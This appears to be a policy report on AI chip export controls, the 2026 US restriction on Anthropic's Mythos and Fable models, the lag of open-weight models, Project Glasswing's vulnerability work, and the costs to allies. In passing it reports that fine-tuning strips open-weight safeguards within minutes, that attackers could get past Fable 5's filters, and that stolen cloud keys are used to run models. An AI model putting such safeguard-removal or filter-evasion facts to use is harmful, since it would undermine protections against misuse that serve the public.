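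BIS tried to anticipate ways around the limit. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese, as does a customer from elsewhere that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that separate sites count together if a network lets them work as a single pool. The exporter must also obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers. If the operator will not provide it, BIS presumes that the exporter knew about the forbidden use.

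The rule also now requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, whatever the chips will be used for. If the recipient is an American company or its subsidiary, the exporter doesn't need a licence but must file monthly reports. Exports to the United Arab Emirates face a similar requirement, with an exception for organisations approved in advance. BIS will judge applications case by case, so it may allow some rentals to continue.

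Data centres that already serve restricted companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. An exception covers systems that only recommend products or content, such as those that suggest products to a shop's customers, but Katten warns that operators may not be able to rely on it. BIS writes in its introduction to the rule that operators serving such systems will also need a licence after 90 days, which seems to contradict the exception.

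Apart from the doubt about BIS's authority over remote access, WilmerHale points out that BIS requires existing data centres to apply for licences without identifying which prohibition those licences would lift. BIS also doesn't define the "significant" computing power that obliges them to apply. BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement between departments.

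BIS also claims that an older rule already required a licence when a restricted company bought the chips or was to use more than half of a data centre's computing power. If so, some deals that Carnegie considered lawful may have been illegal. Holland & Knight's lawyers call BIS's reading an expansive "clarification" (their quotation marks). BIS is asking companies that misread the older rule to report themselves.

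Even if the rule survives in court, companies could rent fewer than 760 chips at each of several unconnected sites. That works well for running models but badly for the main training run, which needs fast connections between the chips. Developers can more easily spread out some later training, such as having a model practise tasks. A company can also hide its ownership, as the resellers of AI accounts do. Because the rule applies to exported chips, it does not seem to cover chips that a Chinese company rents inside the United States. It is too early for any of this to show up in data.

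### Stolen accounts

A thief can use somebody else's cloud account and leave the owner with the bill. In May 2024 the security company Sysdig described attackers who used stolen cloud passwords to run commercial language models, a practice it named LLMjacking. It estimated that one theft could cost the victim more than $46,000 a day. Microsoft later sued a group, accusing it of using access keys (the codes that identify a program to a service) stolen from customers to reach OpenAI's models, and of reselling that access. The buyers had made sexual images of celebrities, among other things. Microsoft named suspects in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

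Those reports describe criminals and resellers, not laboratories building frontier models. They are also more than a year old, and neither measures how much computing power thieves obtain in total. At $3 per chip-hour, $46,000 would rent about 640 chips for a day, so a thief who hijacked an account with permission to rent chips could easily run Kimi K3. To train such a model, the thief would have to use thousands of chips for weeks without the owner or the cloud company noticing, which seems very unlikely.

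### Chips made in China

Chinese companies can also buy AI chips from domestic suppliers, mainly Huawei, which makes the Ascend line. American law cannot stop these chips at the border. In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 per cent as much by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

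In an older, more optimistic analysis, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, SemiAnalysis calculated that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if it devoted all its advanced production lines to them. The two analyses conflict less than they seem to, because a finished AI chip also needs a special kind of fast memory, which Epoch expects to run short.

Developers have trained large models on these chips. In 2025 Huawei's researchers reported training Pangu Ultra MoE on about 6,000 Ascend chips. The model has 718 billion weights, a quarter as many as Kimi K3. But the Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Ascend chips, met persistent technical problems, and gone back to Nvidia's chips for training while using Huawei's to run the model. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*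 says such chips were hard to use for the largest models because many had defects and the supply was divided among many developers.

### Did the chip controls fail?

Chinese open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, and their lag in hacking seems to have shrunk since 2025. Critics conclude that the chip controls failed. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on hardware alone "will largely fail" to slow China down, partly because of smuggling but mainly because developers can now improve models without more chips. It cites DeepSeek, which matched far more expensive American models by using memory better and training on artificial data. Defenders reply that the lag would be even smaller without the controls.

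A simple calculation shows why a short lag doesn't settle the question. Suppose that the effective effort behind the best models, meaning computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods, grows tenfold each year. A rival with equally good methods but only 1/*k* of the computing power will then trail by

12 × log₁₀ *k* months.

A rival with a third of the leader's computing power trails by less than six months, and one with half trails by less than four. Because progress is that fast, even a severe chip shortage causes only a fairly short delay. A lag of a few months is therefore about what one would expect if the controls did restrict China's computing power.

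The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much smuggling shortens the lag. Epoch's figures imply that China had the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s from legal imports and its own factories. Adding 660,000 smuggled ones multiplies the total by about 1.55, which shortens the lag by a little over two months. Across Epoch's range, the reduction is between about one month and more than four. This assumes that the developers nearest the frontier got their share of the smuggled chips and could use them for training, which may well be false.

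There is fairly good evidence that Chinese developers are short of chips. Before the controls, Nvidia supplied 90 per cent of China's AI computing power. Since 2022, by Epoch's estimate, 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself. Chatham House accepts that the controls limit what Chinese companies have. Another small sign is that Moonshot, according to its description of Kimi K3, ran some of its benchmarks on H20s, a weaker chip Nvidia designed to comply with the export rules, instead of the H100s the standard test requires.

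Chatham House is right that better methods can make up for missing chips. Moonshot claims that Kimi K3's design makes it about 2.5 times as compute-efficient as the company's previous model. But American developers can also use published methods, and they have more chips. Better methods close the gap only if Chinese developers improve faster, or if they can copy American methods and outputs while the Americans learn less in return. Distillation may provide some of that advantage.

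The defenders' reply is weak in that they could make it about a lag of any length. The controls may also have partly shortened the lag, by pushing Chinese engineers to use computing power more efficiently and by sending Huawei some customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Overall the controls probably lengthened the lag, since developers on both sides go to great trouble and expense to get more chips, but nobody has measured by how much. Washington loosened its policy on sales of some Nvidia chips to China in January 2026 and restricted rentals in November, which offers a partial test. The defenders' case will look weaker if Chinese developers gain a lot of computing power from legal sales and the lag stays the same, and stronger if the November rule cuts off rentals and the lag grows over the following year.

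## How much time does restricting only the newest models buy?

If a government restricts closed models, the people it excludes must wait until they can get the same abilities another way. They don't have to wait for anything an open-weight model can already do. For a hacking ability that first appeared in 2026, the measured lag suggests a wait of four to seven months. Whether a few months matter depends largely on how fast defenders can fix the vulnerabilities attackers would exploit.

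### The delay for a single task

Suppose a harmful task requires some ability *c*, and a government restricts the closed models that have it on day R. The people it excludes then get the ability on the earliest of three dates:

- O, when a developer publishes an open-weight model with ability *c*
- S, when some company sells them another closed model with ability *c*
- K, when they get the restricted ability anyway, through a copy, a reseller or a theft

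The restriction delays them by

D = min(O, S, K) − R,

or not at all if one of those dates comes before R.

If a restriction covered every closed model and never leaked, only O would matter. If it also began on the day a closed model first reached *c*, the delay would equal the lag between closed and open-weight models. No restriction on closed models can cause a longer delay, and each month the model was on sale before the restriction shortens the delay by a month.

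| Task | Restriction | Other way to get the ability | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models can already do it | Any closed models, at any date | Download | None |
| First possible with Opus 4.6 in February 2026 | All closed models, from April | GLM-5.2, June | 2 months |
| The same | Only models newer than Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 stays on sale | None |
| First possible in April 2026 | All closed models, at once | Open-weight model, August to November | 4 to 7 months |
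| The same, but a thief copies the weights in June | All closed models, at once | The stolen copy | 2 months, for the thief |

The flaws described in Amazon's June 2026 report belong in the first row. According to Anthropic, the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could also find them, so withdrawing Fable 5 could not delay anyone looking for them.

K differs from person to person. If the delay is six months, for example, and a quarter of the excluded users get in through resellers on the first day, the average delay falls to four and a half months. That average is a little misleading because the people who take the trouble to get in are probably not a random sample of the excluded users.

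An open-weight model's safeguards add little delay. *The Open Weight Paradox* cites an AISI finding that training on a few dozen examples can remove them in minutes.

Restricting every new closed model as it appears would keep the excluded people behind, but it would delay their access to any one ability by no more than the lag.

### The abilities that appeared in April 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. If open-weight models trail by the four to seven months that AISI measured, one would match it between 7 August and 7 November. This is an extrapolation, because AISI cautioned that its measurement does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

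People still dispute whether GLM-5.3 is that equal. If it is, the delay fell within the predicted range; if not, it had probably exceeded that range by mid-November.

Very little of this delay came from the government. Anthropic itself decided to keep Mythos Preview from the public. But OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale, so Anthropic's decision delayed nobody for long on tasks that GPT-5.5 would perform for an ordinary customer. Anthropic mainly withheld what Mythos Preview could do and GPT-5.5 could not.

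Anthropic itself then shortened the delay. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report published on 22 May, had stated that no developer yet had safeguards strong enough to release such a model. Less than three weeks later, the company released Fable 5, which has the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5 behind new filters. From then on, attackers could use those abilities as soon as they found a way past the filters. The Commerce Department's order of 12 June added at most 18 days to the delay, and only for people who could get past the filters and needed abilities that other models on sale lacked.

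### Why an ability gets cheaper to reach

Open-weight developers can catch up partly because training methods improve. Pilz, Heim and Brown's *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes two effects of better methods: an access effect, where a developer needs less computation to reach a given level of performance, and a performance effect, where a developer gets a better model if it uses the same amount of computation as before. An earlier paper, *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), made the same distinction for methods that need less training data.

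Pilz, Heim and Brown illustrate the effects with three developers that have different amounts of computing power. The largest is the first to reach some ability X. As methods improve, the second can reach X with its moderate computing power, and eventually the smallest can too. But the same improvements have meanwhile taken the largest developer well beyond X.

The formula that links a chip shortage to a lag also gives a rough idea of these waits. If better methods divide the computation X requires by *g* each year, and budgets stay the same, a developer with 1/*k* of the leader's computing power reaches X later by

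log *k* / log *g* years.

| Computing power compared with the leader's | Wait if *g* = 3 | Wait if *g* = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| One hundredth | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| One thousandth | 6.3 years | 3.9 years |

When a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power reaches a given level of ability, the leader can train a model that would have taken ten times as much computation as that level required with the old methods. The leader therefore keeps encountering new dangerous abilities first and has some time to warn others about them.

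These waits are much longer than the measured lag of a few months, partly because the best open-weight developers have far more than a hundredth of the leaders' computing power and can learn from the leaders' models. For misuse, the more important reason is that a criminal doesn't have to train anything once one of these developers publishes the weights of a model with the ability. If they all stopped publishing, a small group would have to steal a model, find someone to sell it access or train its own, and it could be years before it was able to train one.

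### Why a fixed threshold ages

Better methods also weaken any rule with a fixed compute threshold over time, such as the 10²⁶ operations in the American rule of January 2025. The table shows how many operations a developer would need, after each year of improvement, to match a model that originally took 10²⁶.

| Years later | Threefold gains each year | Sixfold gains each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
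| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

A reasonable central case is that the computation language models need for a given performance falls to a third each year. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that it had halved about every eight months, which is slightly slower.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. If training efficiency triples each year, a developer could match the old 10²⁶ model after two years while only just exceeding that threshold, and would stay well below it if efficiency improves sixfold each year.

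The November 2026 rule's limit on rented chips becomes less effective over time in the same way. A company that stays under it can rent about 750 H100s. If each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training, the company would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. If it started two years later, it could train an equally capable model in 14 months if the computation needed fell threefold each year, or in three and a half months if it fell sixfold each year.

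A regulator can lower the threshold every year, but each cut will bring in more and smaller developers, many of them harmless. The January 2025 rule had a built-in way to raise the threshold as open-weight models improved, but none to lower it. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, points out that the EU's law does require the European Commission to keep the law's criteria up to date. Caputo also worries that regulators depend in practice on knowing the few companies at the frontier. If methods other than ever-larger training runs let many more companies reach the frontier, regulators may not know whom to watch.

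### Is a short delay worth having?

Suppose that once criminals have a certain ability, there is a 2 per cent chance each year that they use it in an attack that kills a million people. Delaying their access by six months prevents 10,000 deaths on average, even if nobody uses the time to prepare. These numbers are invented, and for most abilities the danger is far smaller. If defenders do use the time, the yearly chance of an attack may also be lower afterwards. People who hold the three well-known positions on the spread of AI disagree mostly about which of these benefits to expect and what would have to be given up to get them.

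In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue for nonproliferation. They want states to keep the most dangerous AI abilities from terrorists and other rogue groups, much as states restrict the materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. This would mean tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights against theft, and building safeguards into the models. They argue for this because they think some technologies favour the attacker. An engineered virus could spread faster than anyone could make a vaccine, and the operators of power grids and water systems are slow to update their software. They also think rival states share an interest in nonproliferation, since terrorists could threaten all of them.

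Helen Toner, a researcher at the think tank CSET and a former OpenAI board member, replied in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) that uranium enrichment remains difficult and expensive, while the cost of reaching a given AI ability falls quickly. A government trying to restrict an ability permanently would have to control more people and more ordinary computers every year. Toner proposes strengthening society's defences during what she calls an adaptation buffer, the time between when an ability first appears at the frontier and when it becomes widely available.

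Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), arguing that nonproliferation is infeasible because the knowledge needed to build models is widespread and a single developer outside the agreement could undo it. They also think that trying would do damage by concentrating AI in a few companies whose failures would affect everybody. They prefer resilience, meaning defences that work whichever model the attacker uses. For instance, a mail filter can check a phishing email's sender and links, while the model that wrote the email may have received only a request for a polite message to a colleague.

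*The Open Weight Paradox* adds that restrictions without a supervised alternative push people towards hidden channels, where nobody can audit what they do. It cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity managers, in which 69 per cent suspected or had evidence that employees were using banned public AI tools. The survey is good evidence that people get around workplace bans to do ordinary work, but weaker evidence about attackers, who would try to avoid supervision in any case.

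Toner, Narayanan and Kapoor make the stronger case on the facts about closed models. A restriction that exempts open-weight models cannot hold back an ability for longer than those models take to catch up, so it does not achieve nonproliferation in Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's sense. They propose much more than such a restriction, however. "Infeasible" is also too strong for short periods, since Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public for months.

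Toner's argument works best for hacking. A developer can repair a program within days of learning about a flaw, so a few months could be enough to remove many of the flaws that a new model would find. Stockpiling protective equipment or developing new vaccines takes much longer, and improving ventilation in public buildings could take decades. In biology, a delay of a few months would therefore mostly postpone the danger. Even that would be worth something if Hendrycks and his colleagues are right about how bad the worst attacks could be, but a government that wanted a delay of years would need to do more than restrict closed models.

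### What defenders did with the time

Project Glasswing is a large test of whether defenders can use such a window. Anthropic launched it on 7 April with 11 other organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and gave more than 40 others access to Mythos Preview as well. The launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), predicted that such abilities would soon spread and described the project as an urgent attempt to use them for defence. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

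Within about a month, the large partner companies had counted more than 10,000 flaws that they considered high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. From April to July the partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws of all kinds, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds that there had been more than 9,300 patches by October, and that the data came from only 33 organisations. These organisations were reporting on themselves. One patch can repair several flaws, so dividing patches by flaws would not give the share repaired.

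Progress was slower in open-source software, which companies everywhere build on and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported flaws to their maintainers, often after an outside firm had confirmed them. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post on a security mailing list, quotes the figures for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) has since published those for 2 November. The figures cover all Claude models and all levels of severity.

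| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws with a known patch | 97 | 629 |
| Flaws reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and patched about three flaws a day. The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number still unpatched tripled. Some backlog is unavoidable, since a maintainer who learned of a flaw on 31 October could hardly have repaired it by 2 November. Anthropic may also have missed patches that maintainers released without announcing them. More than 3,000 of the reports went to maintainers without an outside check, and some may be false alarms.

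In May Anthropic wrote that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average can include only flaws already patched, so it leaves out the slowest cases. At the time, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported, and some had asked the company to send reports more slowly.

Outsiders have been less impressed. Patrick Garrity, in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September. The dashboard has 629, and the reason for the difference is unclear. Garrity also credited Anthropic with finding 442 published flaws and knew of only two that attackers had exploited. Most of the flaws may have been of little use to attackers, or users may have installed the patches in time. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program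 for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's newer automated scanning service. They accepted six, all of low severity, and had yet to assess the other nine.

The security specialist Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing details. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) also denied that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Mozilla's experience is evidence against this, although Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

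Defenders did some of this work without the restricted model. In three weeks, companies used Opus 4.7, which was on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws, over three times as many as the open-source maintainers had patched by November. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to the companies repairing their own code, whereas an open-source fix usually has to wait for a volunteer. This result fits well with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the people available to make repairs mattered more than exclusive access to the best model.

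Anthropic has also concluded that flaws do not stay secret for long. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the normal wait between reporting a serious flaw and publishing it from 90 days to 30, starting in January 2027. The old deadline was based on the assumption that two people were unlikely to find the same flaw independently, but Anthropic now sees this happen more often as models improve, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, will shorten its own deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. The useful head start on an individual flaw may therefore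 be only about a month, even if open-weight models trail by half a year, because other closed models can find the flaw in the meantime.

GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed that a published fix also helps attackers, so anyone who delays updating remains exposed. Anthropic counted patches but not how many users had installed them.

At their pace from May to November, open-source maintainers would need almost four years to clear the reports they already had, even if no more arrived. Three extra months of delay would make little difference to that backlog, but more people to write and check patches would help. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for groups that help maintainers, partly to automate patching. The credits pay for model use, so they will help most if the models can write patches that maintainers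 will accept with little checking.

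## What do the restrictions cost those who impose them and their allies?

If a restriction delays attackers by only a few months, even moderate harm could outweigh the benefit. After June 2026, critics claimed that the United States had lost its allies' trust, driven customers to Chinese models, weakened friendly countries' defences and locked engineers out of their own work. Some of these claims have much stronger evidence than others.

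### What allied governments said and did

Days after the shutdown, President Macron told the G7 summit in France that American AI companies and the economies that build on their models would be damaged if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, according to National Law Review. Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026) reports that he called the order "strictly nationalist" but thought it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was milder, saying that nobody had done anything wrong but that countries would be if they did not "build out and diversify" (Los Angeles Times' *Canada’s Mark Carney says U.S. AI restrictions underscore risks of dependence* (2026)).

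At the summit, European leaders mostly asked for more access to American models. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, called it a "mutual interest" that European companies could safely use the best ones, and diplomats discussed a group of "trusted partners" (The National, *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs*, 2026). Carney still saw "a good flow of information" between Canadian and American officials (Erkul Dayanc, *Canadian premier warns AI export ban shows risks of reliance*, 2026). Allies that ask for access to American models now can still want an alternative later.

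There is much less evidence that anyone changed course. Macron promised more money for French AI as insurance against a breakdown in cooperation. A Commission spokesman said that officials were examining the practical effects on European users, according to the Swedish news site Omni's *Kanada efter AI-stoppet*. The Commission had released its package of measures to support European AI before the order. Semafor's *France’s spy agency drops Palantir* reports that the agency replaced the American software company Palantir with a French rival, and mentions the Anthropic order as a reason for growing concern in Europe. But it shows no link between the order and the agency's decision, and Palantir's product is not a frontier model.

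James Lewis of CEPA writes that European and Asian customers are now looking for less erratic suppliers, but he names none. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, found caution among government contractors and a surge in public use of Claude. Their account covers the whole dispute since February, so it can't isolate the effect of the June order, but it doesn't suggest that customers left in large numbers.

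Almost all the evidence of lost trust therefore consists of statements. The loss may still be real, since governments take years to change suppliers and would probably not have finished by November.

### Did customers move to Chinese models?

The most quoted figures come from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to many companies' models. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) report in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent among the top models in 2026. Earlier and later figures appear in ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*, Gülen's *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (2026), CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) and eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage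 on OpenRouter* (2026).

| Date | Chinese share of tokens | Which tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 1.2% (open-weight models only) | All | ARY News |
| 2025, at its highest | Nearly 30% (open-weight models only) | All | ARY News |
| February 2026 | 61% | All | Gülen |
| April 2026 | 52% | Nine largest developers | CodeSOTA |
| Mid-2026 | About 61% | Top models | Graylin and Rosenwasser |
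| Early July 2026 | 63% | American companies' use | eWeek |

The share had already reached 61 per cent in February, more than three months before the order. The later differences are small and may come from the changing definitions. Finding any effect of the order would require weekly figures on a single definition, with foreign and American customers separated. Foreign companies had more reason to fear a rule about nationality, but American companies had moved too, from under 10 per cent a year earlier to 63 per cent in July. Something else must explain most of the American companies' move.

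Price is the obvious possible explanation. *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, by the market-research firm Sacra, describes developers replacing expensive frontier models with cheap open-weight ones for easier tasks. It also reports that traffic to Chinese models grew sevenfold from March to August. That growth is weak evidence about June, because the period began well before the order and the whole platform was growing fast.

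Token counts are also a poor measure of how much business American developers lost. CodeSOTA notes that some companies' tokens cost 10 to 30 times as much as others'. If Chinese models handle 61 per cent of the tokens and tokens from other models cost ten times as much, the other models would still earn about 86 per cent of the revenue.

OpenRouter's figures also cover only part of the market. They omit traffic from customers who buy directly from a developer or its cloud partner, as large companies often do. They also omit the use of models that people download and run themselves, which may be considerable. National Law Review reports that Alibaba's Qwen models have passed a billion downloads.

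Graylin and Rosenwasser use the OpenRouter figures to suggest that the older chip controls pushed Chinese developers to build cheaper models and give them away. They also call GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released the day after the June order, the market's "reply". Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Qwen a day later. Z.ai could have timed and marketed its release in reply to the order, but it cannot have built the model in reply, because training one takes far longer than a day. Graylin and Rosenwasser say more carefully that the announcements were meant to highlight independence from American policy, which is a claim about marketing.

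The Japanese company Sakana advertised its model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", so some sellers evidently believe that customers worry about being cut off. It is still unknown whether many customers have bought a different model for that reason. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) says only that countries "may" turn to Chinese AI, and the evidence does not support a much stronger claim.

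### What defenders lost

Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses that had built the models into their operations had to stop in the middle of tasks. Customers who reached the models through the major cloud companies lost access at the same time as everyone else, because the legal duty applied to Anthropic. They usually had no contractual remedy. Companies plan for suppliers that fail, but Anthropic had not failed and could not legally restore the service.

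Losing Fable 5 probably did limited damage. Few companies could have come to depend on it in the three days it was on sale, and Opus 4.8 remained available. The same order would do much more harm if it covered a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year.

Security teams with access to Mythos 5 had more to lose, since Anthropic had given it to them to find flaws. Open-source projects, however, lacked people to fix the flaws. Their maintainers already had far more reports than they could handle, so two weeks with fewer new ones would hardly have changed how many flaws they fixed. A company that repairs its own code quickly could have lost more. Woodward and Rogoyski give no figures for attacks that succeeded or flaws that stayed open because the models were off.

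Allied defenders had to wait longer than American ones because the list of 26 June covered only American institutions. The delay affected European electricity companies, for example, although the United States had no obvious security reason to want European grids less well defended.

Woodward and Rogoyski accept that the danger to allies is mostly in the future. Attackers still get in mainly through basic security failings, and defenders can sort logs, review code and decide which patches are urgent without a frontier model. They worry that under a longer restriction, a country's defenders would lose the best models while its attackers kept ones that are nearly as good.

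A restriction on all foreigners that can be evaded may delay allied defenders for longer than some of the attackers it is meant to stop, because honest defenders have fewer ways around it than criminals do. Both can download an open-weight model once one matches the restricted model. Until then, a criminal can buy access from a reseller who uses forged documents, but a hospital or power company will not.

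### What a nationality rule does to a laboratory

Graylin and Rosenwasser cite a finding by the research group MacroPolo that more than two thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States trained abroad. They add that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born, and conclude that a ban on foreign nationals bars most of the laboratories' engineers from their own best models.

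Those numbers don't support the conclusion, because many people born or trained abroad have since become American citizens or permanent residents, and the rules on deemed exports do not apply to them. The share of engineers whom the order barred must be well below 70 per cent, but there is no published figure for it.

Barring even a much smaller share of engineers from using a model could cause serious trouble, because they couldn't test it, look for ways past its safeguards or compare its successor with it. In June Anthropic was under pressure to fix a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, and the order presumably kept some of the people who knew the model best from helping. The government took two weeks to exempt Anthropic's foreign employees from the restrictions on Mythos 5, although the January 2025 rule on weights had included such an exemption from the start.

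A longer or repeated ban might also discourage people from moving to the United States. According to Stanford's AI Index, cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, the number of AI researchers and developers who move there has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, including an 80 per cent fall in 2025 alone. That decline came before the June order, and Woodward and Rogoyski attribute some of the pressure on recruitment to immigration policy. But a further loss would harm American laboratories more now than when researchers were arriving in large numbers. Graylin and Rosenwasser name nobody who resigned or refused a job because of the order.

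### Why friends build substitutes

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the most lasting cost comes from showing that access can be denied. Once a country knows that another state can cut it off from something important, it has a reason to build its own version, even if the two are friendly and the other state has not yet done so.

One example is satellite navigation. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian signal of its GPS satellites less accurate than the military one. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe decided to build its own system, Galileo, while Russia restored an older one, GLONASS, and China developed BeiDou. Together the three projects cost tens of billions of dollars. Only Galileo is evidence of how allies respond, since Russia and China would have wanted their own military systems anyway. Europe also had other motives,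 including support for its space industry.

Promises of access are in one respect harder to believe for AI than for GPS, which the American government runs itself. AI models belong to private companies with duties to their shareholders and creditors, so an ally has to trust both the company and the government. But those companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which gives them a strong reason to oppose a cut-off, although this did not prevent one in June.

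The comparison with GPS also suggests that the United States may lose influence more than customers. People did not stop using GPS when Europe's Galileo system appeared, and an ordinary phone can use both. But the United States can no longer deprive Europe of satellite navigation by turning off GPS. If allies build adequate substitutes for American models, future restrictions on those models will have less effect.

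Copying a frontier model is much harder than copying GPS, though. A navigation system that was accurate enough ten years ago is still useful, but a country that matched the best AI model of 2026 would soon fall behind again and have to spend even more to match the next one.

### What "sovereign AI" can mean

Governments use "sovereign AI" to mean anything from complete self-sufficiency to buying from local companies, so Woodward and Rogoyski ask what a country can control and at what price. They rule out training frontier models as an option for almost every country, since other options cost far less. A cluster of 100,000 chips alone costs three to five billion dollars. The government would also have to pay researchers, who are scarce everywhere, and keep reinvesting.

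| What a country can have | Approximate cost | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic computers that run open-weight or licensed models for the government and essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Loss of access to a foreign model |
| Legal control of data and the right to audit AI systems | Modest | Foreign access to sensitive data |
| Open-weight models adapted to national languages and needs | Under ten million dollars per model | Neglect by foreign companies |
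| Staff who can test, adapt and run models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Inability to judge or use what is available |

These figures are rough estimates by Woodward and Rogoyski, who also advise governments to store the weights of a fallback model in their own countries and practise switching to it. A government that only rents an open-weight model from a foreign service can lose access to it, just as it can with a closed model.

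Britain shows how far a rich country can get with this approach. Its government has committed £2 billion to increase public computing power twentyfold by 2030. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while one frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain is buying the ability to run, test and adapt models, and that its remaining weakness is chiefly diplomatic, because British spending cannot guarantee access to American models.

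Many national AI projects also depend on the countries they are meant to provide independence from. About 70 per cent of the projects in an index from the think tank CNAS have a foreign partner, and four fifths of those partners are American. According to National Law Review, Singapore's main national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2 Think both use Alibaba's Qwen as their base. They are fairly well protected against an American cut-off because they already have Qwen's weights, but China could restrict the next version.

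Most of this spending began before June 2026, so it is not a cost of the order. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* describes leaders in New Delhi who wanted some independence from the American and Chinese systems, though their ability to achieve it was "very much in doubt". The June order gave such leaders a better argument for domestic spending. If Woodward and Rogoyski are right about the economics, many will end up with a fallback good enough for routine work and will still want American models for the rest.

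### Could a restriction cost less?

Several critics of the June order accept that some restriction could be reasonable. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that a control "could be justifiable" if a model's safeguards might fail and give attackers an advantage against banks or infrastructure. The Stimson Center, which prefers stronger defences to limits on access, concedes that temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos because it was the first model of its kind. If a model could help someone disable a hospital system, it would be reasonable to go without it for eighteen days while its safeguards were repaired.

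Much of the harm arose because the government published no criteria, gave users no warning and at first made no exception for allies. Woodward and Rogoyski propose published criteria, consultation with allies beforehand, and arrangements that let allied security agencies, operators of essential services and incident responders keep access when everyone else loses it. Under these arrangements, the European electricity company would have kept access to Mythos 5 in June.

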